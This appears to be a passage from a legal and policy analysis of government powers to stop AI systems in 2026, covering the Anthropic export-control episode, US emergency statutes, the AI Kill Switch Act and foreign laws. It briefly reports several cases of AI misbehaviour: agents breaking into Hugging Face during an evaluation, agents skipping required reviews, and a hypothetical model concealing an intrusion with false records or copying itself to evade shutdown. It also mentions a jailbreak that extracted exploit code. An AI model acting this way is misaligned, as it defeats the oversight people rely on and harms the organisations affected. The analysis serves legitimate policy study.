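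Cole's argument is harder to test, since nobody records the emergency measures a government considered and rejected. *Youngstown* offers some support, because presidents and their lawyers have had to work within Jackson's framework since. But a precedent restrains only a government that expects to obey the courts. South Korea's Constitutional Court could remove Yoon only because legislators had already voted down martial law and impeached him.

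## How the US government acted against AI developers in 2026 without a dedicated law

The US government restricted AI developers three times in 2026, each time without a law written for the purpose. In March the Pentagon used procurement law to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the company's models from military work. In June the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, and the company withdrew them from everyone for almost three weeks. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of a new model because the government asked it to, without issuing a legal order.

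### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026.

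Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two procurement laws against Anthropic that were meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers Pentagon contracts for military information systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, could also lead to the company's exclusion from civilian agency contracts after a further review. No American company had publicly received a designation under these laws before, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

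Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It said Hegseth was punishing it for its views on AI safety, which would violate its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond. The Justice Department said Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its opinions, and that the company's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation.

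| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Blocked the designation as apparent retaliation |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| August | Federal district court in California | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Found the designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Upheld the designation by two to one |

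In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no real basis for expecting sabotage. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reposted news report, quotes her ruling. The Washington court read the other law broadly, holding that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent if it might limit functions the government needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

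The Pentagon reasonably argued that it should not depend on software whose supplier could refuse a mission. But it could have met that concern by switching suppliers, and the designation also bound other contractors. The Washington court's reading allows officials to use a law written against saboteurs to penalise a domestic company for the terms it offers. But the law covers only purchases by the government and its contractors, so the public could keep using Claude.

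### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom it could choose together with officials.

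Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a major developer could decline to take part. The order also does not specify who can stop a model once it is on sale.

### From 9 June to 1 July

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use it. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. US officials had helped test those safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government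 had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns about the model with senior officials. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Amazon researchers had found prompts, known as jailbreaks, that made Fable give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. Amazon was not a neutral informant, but it also had reasons not to harm Anthropic, since it is a major investor in the company and supplies it with computing power.

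Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not describe the threat.

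At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

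Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter the next day. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

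Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. He let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide.

### The stated reason and the missing evidence

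Lutnick wrote that there was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not say what evidence he had or which military uses he feared. He also did not explain why a risk from a few countries required him to restrict every foreigner, including a Canadian lawyer or a British researcher at Anthropic.

Officials gave other reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a fear that someone in China had already gained access to Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also complained that Anthropic had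 failed to "honor" the executive order. But the order made participation voluntary and gave agencies until 1 August to design the framework.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of that kind, no developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

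Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had made Fable identify a number of vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including some of its own older ones and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

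Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large financial interest in finding the jailbreak harmless. But it named the models, so others could try to repeat the tests, and the government has published no test that contradicts its results. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says researchers from that same centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

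At first, the government had good reasons to act secretly and quickly. Publishing a working jailbreak would have helped attackers, and officials who believed millions of people could now use a cyber weapon could not spend months writing a rule. Neither reason explains why officials gave Anthropic no written finding, since the company needed the details to fix the problem.

### The six parts of an emergency power

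The Commerce Department's order had the effect of an emergency power without most of the usual structure.

| Part | What existed in June 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An official's finding of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | A public standard for when a model is too dangerous |
| Declaring authority | The commerce secretary | The agreement of any other department |
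| Permitted measures | A licence requirement for foreign nationals | Express authority to withdraw a model from Americans |
| Duration | Until further notice | An end date or a renewal vote |
| Checks | Questions from members of Congress and a customer's lawsuit | A hearing for the company, or a deadline for a court to rule |
| Return to normal law | Negotiated approval in stages | Published conditions for lifting the order |

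Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally help review applications for such licences, but they do not have to approve the letter. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the House members asked whether Commerce had bypassed the interagency and public notice process.

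The order did not bar American citizens from using Fable. But Lutnick made it effective immediately, when Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, and so he achieved a shutdown that export control law does not authorise him to order. A developer that checked passports might have kept its American customers.

The courts were a weak check. Congress has exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law normally used to challenge a federal agency, so a challenger has to argue that the government violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Legion argued that the directive went beyond the statute, but the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. It could then argue that the case was moot, as Canada's government did after its nine-day emergency.

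The restrictions ended after 18 days because Anthropic and the government reached a deal. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that officials restored access in stages and on the basis of evidence, which existing laws on stopping AI rarely provide for. That was sensible, but nobody outside the talks could see the terms in advance. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements (quoted in Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*).

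These promises closely resemble the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409. Kessler linked the two in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the order's pathway. Six weeks earlier, on 2 June, the president had disclaimed mandatory preclearance.

Whether the government abused its power in June depends partly on motive, and the evidence conflicts. Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But it lifted the order within three weeks, and the Amazon report gave it a genuine reason to look at Fable. Without a public standard, even an honest official could not show that he would have treated another company the same way.

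### OpenAI's delayed release

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the model could do and given officials the partners' names. The government approved them one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks, in an announcement quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The general release came on about 9 July.

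Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest, and that the government's formal leverage came from voluntary testing agreements dating to 2024. But OpenAI had also just seen its main competitor lose its best product for two weeks. It may have thought the delay was prudent too, since a staged release lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them.

OpenAI's delay is harder to examine than Anthropic's shutdown because officials issued no order that a customer could challenge, made no public finding and set no deadline. In Anthropic's case, members of Congress could at least ask Lutnick which statute he had used. A new pause law would not necessarily bring informal requests for delay under legal control, because a government that can get a delay by asking has little reason to use a formal power with conditions attached.

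### How far export controls reach

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, in the Commerce Department's regulations, lets it require a licence where goods or technology might reach certain countries' military intelligence services. The department had never used the first provision before, according to an export control expert who spoke to Reuters.

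The main legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Officials can clearly control a model's weights, but the weights of Fable and Mythos stay on servers while users send questions and receive answers over the internet. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the fault.

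The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests most members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government has two replies. The first is that access may eventually transfer the technology, because someone abroad can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process known as distillation. The second is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts the first reply. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner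 in the United States as an export. The second reply is better, but it would support a ban on those answers rather than on the whole model.

Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible legal framework, while the Harvard essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The Supreme Court's tariff judgment of February 2026 favours the sceptics, because the Court refused to find a large new power in general words about imports.

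Even on the government's reading, export controls are much narrower than a general power to pause AI development. They do not restrict Americans who use a model in the United States. They also largely exclude software that its developer has already published, so they are of little use against a model whose weights anyone can download. A company that trains a model in Texas is not exporting anything, so the government could not order the training to stop, though it could disrupt the work by barring the company's foreign researchers.

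### Export controls without a statute

Export controls have also rested on emergency powers. Congress passed the Export Administration Act in 1979 with an expiry date, and the Act lapsed in 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001 when Congress could not agree on a replacement. Each time, the president declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and kept the same regulations in force.

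The last of these arrangements continued for 17 years, until Congress passed the 2018 Act. In the 1994 and 2001 declarations, the presidents described the threat as foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology after the earlier Act expired, so they were treating Congress's failure to renew that law as part of the emergency.

Doing this was defensible, since hardly anyone in Congress wanted to let companies sell missile parts freely, and exporters needed stable rules. But the arrangement, like the grace period for section 702, removed most of the pressure to settle the disagreement. Presidents also kept renewing the 2001 emergency after the new Act passed. An expiry date on a future AI law could fail in the same way if a president could use an older emergency statute to continue its restrictions.

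### Other laws a president might use

IEEPA would be a difficult basis for an order against an AI model. The threat used to justify the order must come largely from outside the United States, and the president can restrict only dealings that involve a foreign country or foreign national, which excludes an American company selling a service to Americans. The law's Berman Amendment also exempts "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress added it so that sanctions would not stop people from exchanging books, films and news with citizens of hostile countries.

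In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under IEEPA. An AI developer could argue that its model's answers are also informational material, and Legion has made a similar argument against the June directive. The exception does not cover some information that the government already controls to prevent the spread of weapons, so a president might be able to restrict answers about building a missile but not a model that also writes essays and tax advice.

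The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to secure production for national defence, which is the opposite of a pause. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put government orders first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on very large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act does not expressly allow the president to ban a product. He might try to stop a training run by allocating its chips or computing time to someone else, but no court has considered such a use. The Act also let the government requisition property until Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

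Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off switch. If the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he may close any facility for communication by wire or put it under government control. The definition is broad enough to cover the cables connecting a data centre to the internet, but it is less clear whether it covers the computers inside. An order to close the whole data centre would also cut off the hospitals, banks and shops that use it.

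The president's power under section 706 ends no later than six months after the war or threat of war does. The section also lets Congress end it sooner by concurrent resolution, but the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *Chadha* probably makes such a resolution ineffective. The president decides whether a threat of war exists. If an American company lost control of its own model, he would have to describe an industrial accident as a threat of war before he could use the power.

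### Cutting off the electricity

Officials who could not stop a model by other means might try to cut its power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper dated 28 October, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. They place it last in a series of six responses:

1. The developer or the company using the model detects the problem.
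2. They disconnect the model from the network or cancel its passwords and accounts.
3. The developer shuts the model down.
4. The operator of the data centre shuts down the machines.
5. The government makes internet companies disconnect the site.
6. A utility cuts off the electricity.

In one example, a developer licenses a model to a medium-sized firm, which adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The model breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false records so that nobody there notices. The developer has no control over the adapted version or the hardware, so it cannot switch the model off. The data centre's operator could, but it might be unwilling or unreachable, and a court order would take time.

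Cutting the electricity might then achieve nothing. In two recent incidents, data centres that lost grid power kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to find the right building. The paper adds that none of this would help against a system that could copy itself elsewhere faster than anyone could issue an order.

The paper deliberately leaves out emergencies so grave that officials might ignore the law. A president who believed thousands of lives were at risk would probably send people to the data centre and argue about his authority afterwards, as Truman did with the steel mills. The legal gap matters more in less extreme cases like the one in the example, where the harm is serious but a utility's lawyers would still ask which statute required the utility to act.

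Barnett, Scher and Abecassis thought that shutting down a system confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward, and technically they may be right. In June, Anthropic switched off both models within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, because it controlled them and chose to comply despite its objections. A similar letter would have done little against the system in the Brown example, which no cooperative company could turn off.

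## Laws and bills that would let governments stop AI systems

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would give the US government a power written specifically to stop AI systems. British legislators have proposed powers over data centres, and laws in the EU, South Korea, Vietnam and China already let officials suspend or withdraw some AI systems or services. Few of these measures set an end date for a stop or conditions for lifting it.

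### The AI Kill Switch Act

The sponsors wanted a replacement for the method the government had used in June, when, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The U.S. House of Representatives text covers a company that meets three tests:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
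- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The revenue test would also exclude the medium-sized firm in the Brown University example, which adapted a licensed model and lost control of it.

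The revenue test is also hard to apply to new models. Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the Act would not have covered Fable until 2027. If it applies to a company's large models as a group, the Act could have covered Fable at once. The secretary of homeland security would issue the orders and also help decide who must obey them, because the bill tells the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Those updates could settle how the revenue test applies to new models.

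Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary must consider a graduated framework, which could begin with slowing a model down or disabling one capability and could include moving customers to an older version. The secretary must also consider whether a stop might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

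The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

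Only the second requires any harm, and the fourth is very broad. In *Cyber security*, Miller describes AI agents at his company, HelmGuard, that changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. Nobody was hurt, but if those agents ran on a covered model, a literal reading would let the secretary treat their behavior as a loss of control. The proportionality rule should prevent a full shutdown over a skipped review, though a court might have to enforce it.

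In another respect, the trigger is narrower than some supporters think. The bill requires a finding that an incident "has occurred" before the government can issue an emergency order. Credible risk matters only for the graduated framework that companies must be ready to apply. Yet Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

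The four incidents don't count if they happen during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because laboratories might otherwise stop looking for dangerous behaviour. But it means the bill might not have applied to either event its sponsors cited. In June, Amazon's researchers found Fable's weakness by testing it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during an internal evaluation.

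Anadolu Agency concluded that the July incident might not have activated the proposed law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds a second difficulty: the bill covers systems offered to third parties, but OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company would also have an argument.

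The bill gives the secretary no clear power over training. The measures it lists only stop people from using a system that the company already offers to customers, so a developer could train a more dangerous successor throughout a shutdown. By contrast, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to stop a training run as well as the finished model and any versions they controlled, as Perez notes.

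The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom could block the order. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could inspect its premises to verify compliance. Because the weights would be preserved, a company could restore a model after a mistaken order.

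The bill does not specify what the company must show before it may restart. An order has no expiry date, so it would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. The secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the finding and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill does not suspend the order during that case or give the court a deadline, though the judges could presumably grant interim relief under their ordinary rules. In April 2026 the same court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic,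 and it did not decide that case until late September. Only the company can bring this challenge, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another legal route.

A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue from the technology at a company that only just met the revenue test. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The bill makes an exception for a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose shutdown failed because the switch did not work, as long as it fixed the switch in time.

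Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident, which is slow for an emergency law. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As Perez points out, neither state gives the officials who receive those reports any power to stop the model.

On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it fails, he could reintroduce it in the next House, which his party will control and where he will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project has also called for the government to have the authority to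 halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. President Trump could still veto any such bill.

### A switch for companies only

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Anews reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and the software doctors use to analyse prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate has not passed the bill.

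Kennedy's bill gives officials no power that they could abuse. But it would not have settled the disagreement in June, when Anthropic had a working switch and saw no good reason to use it. The bill would mainly help when a company wants to stop its own system but is unable to.

Perez classified 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In 632 of them, the system could in principle have been stopped, but nobody stopped it because either the technology or the authority to do so was missing. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these. Among the 35 of the 632 incidents that involved autonomous systems, however, the technology was missing in 30. That supports a duty to build an off switch, although most of the 30 systems were vehicles and robots and only six were software agents.

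These numbers are rough. Two language models did the first round of classification and agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also counted harms from deepfakes as legal gaps, which raises the legal share, and he warns that another reader might classify many of them differently.

### The British amendments

In the spring of 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's security rules for essential services. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the amendment would let a secretary of state shut down an AI system, or the data centre hosting it, if the system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Data centres would have to install equipment for this purpose and hold regular emergency exercises. Eleven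 MPs, including some Conservatives, supported the proposal.

Sobel's proposal would let the minister act on a risk, without waiting for an incident. The power would cover the data centre as well as the company that runs the model, which would help if that company could not or would not act. But closing a data centre could also cut off customers who have nothing to do with the AI system.

The minister would have to give the operator as much notice as possible, so that the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. In a fast-moving attack, there might be no notice. After an incident, the data centre would have to take measures to reduce the risk and monitor for further incidents before it could resume operating. The Kill Switch Act sets no such conditions for restarting.

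Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He presented it as a last resort and a "democratically accountable" way to stop a runaway system, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the idea. But in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he warned that Britain's reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries an effective kill switch over its infrastructure. The American order in June, for example, had cut British users off from Fable without any British decision.

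The government rejected the kill switch in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. That is a fair objection to a ban on a model that runs abroad. Andrea Miotti, whose group ControlAI campaigned for Sobel's amendment, describes a case in which attackers use a data centre in Britain. The objection is weaker there, because British officials would be best placed to shut the data centre down.

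Ministers chose to gather information instead. On 12 October they announced that they would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). They tabled their own amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with further regulations to follow.

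Accounts of that amendment differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller describes a clause that lets the government collect information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and leaves reporting of near misses voluntary at most. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

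The Lords added the government's clause. The bill then returned to the Commons for a major vote on 24 November (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The government has adopted neither kill-switch amendment. In September Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill to halt the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

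### Powers already in force

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may make such a request where it is "necessary and appropriate". Before it can request measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. The article does not repeat this condition for a withdrawal, although a withdrawal is the harsher step. The Commission's staff may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. The article sets no time limit on a withdrawal and no conditions for a return to the market. It also gives the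 Commission no power to stop training or to switch off a model that runs outside the EU.

Another part of the Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to have a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez points out that the button is for the organisation using the system, and that no public authority may press it. National regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous high-risk system, but they may give the company up to 15 working days to comply.

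The EU also has an emergency power over the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission proposed it during the final negotiations on the Digital Services Act in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, and other organisations objected that the Commission could declare an EU-wide emergency on its own and then restrict what people could read and publish. The final version, Article 36, answered some of these objections:

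- A crisis requires extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it.
- The Commission can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators.
- The measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and may last no more than three months. The Commission can extend them by up to three months if the board recommends it.
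- The platform chooses the specific measures it will take.
- The Commission must publish its decision and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states.

Parliament still gets no vote. Article 36 is also poorly suited to stopping an AI system, because the company chooses the measures and it covers AI only when the AI is part of a very large platform or search engine. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Commission sent formal questions to X, Meta and TikTok under the Act's ordinary rules. It did not use Article 36, which required a recommendation from a board that did not yet exist.

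Some Asian laws come closer to letting governments stop a running system. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated institution supports it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the competent state agency require the temporary suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service whose provider refuses to correct violations, but they acquired this power mainly to control content.

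### Two forerunners

In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency if an attack on computer networks threatened critical infrastructure, and officials could then have ordered the operators of that infrastructure to take emergency measures. The measures would have lasted 30 days at a time. A committee later amended the bill to require Congress to approve any that continued beyond 120 days.

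Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 of the Communications Act already gave the president broader powers, and that their bill required the least disruptive measures feasible. Lieberman had made this harder to believe by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that America needed the same ability. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. The senators introduced a new version weeks later, which expressly denied the president any authority to shut down the internet. The full Senate never voted on either bill.

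In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency to license the most advanced systems. Its emergency chapter would have let the president respond to a major security risk from AI, and let the head of the agency act alone for up to 60 days. The measures ranged from suspending one developer's permit to imposing a general moratorium. This power was much wider than Lieu and Moran's, because it covered training and could apply to companies that had caused no incident. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

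### How the powers compare

The table sets out the main powers that would let a government order a stop, with their status in December 2026.

| Power and status | Trigger | Decider | Duration | Legislature | Courts | Restart rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | One of four kinds of incident, outside testing | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two other officials | No limit | Receives a report | Appeals court in Washington; no automatic suspension and no deadline | None |
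| Sobel's amendment in the UK (not adopted) | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | A secretary of state | No limit reported | No role reported | High Court challenge | Risk reduction and monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | No limit | None | EU courts can review fines | None |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 36 (in force) | Serious threat to public security or health | European Commission, if national regulators recommend it | Three months, with extension | Receives reports | EU courts can annul the decision | Measures end with the period |
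| South Korea, Article 60 (in force) | Imminent harm to life or body | Head of any central agency | No limit | None | None in the article | None |
| Vietnam, Article 12 (in force) | Serious incident | Competent state agency | Temporary, with no set limit | None | None in the article | None |

Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make a stop possible. The seven are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. California's law qualifies only because it requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labels on AI-generated content.

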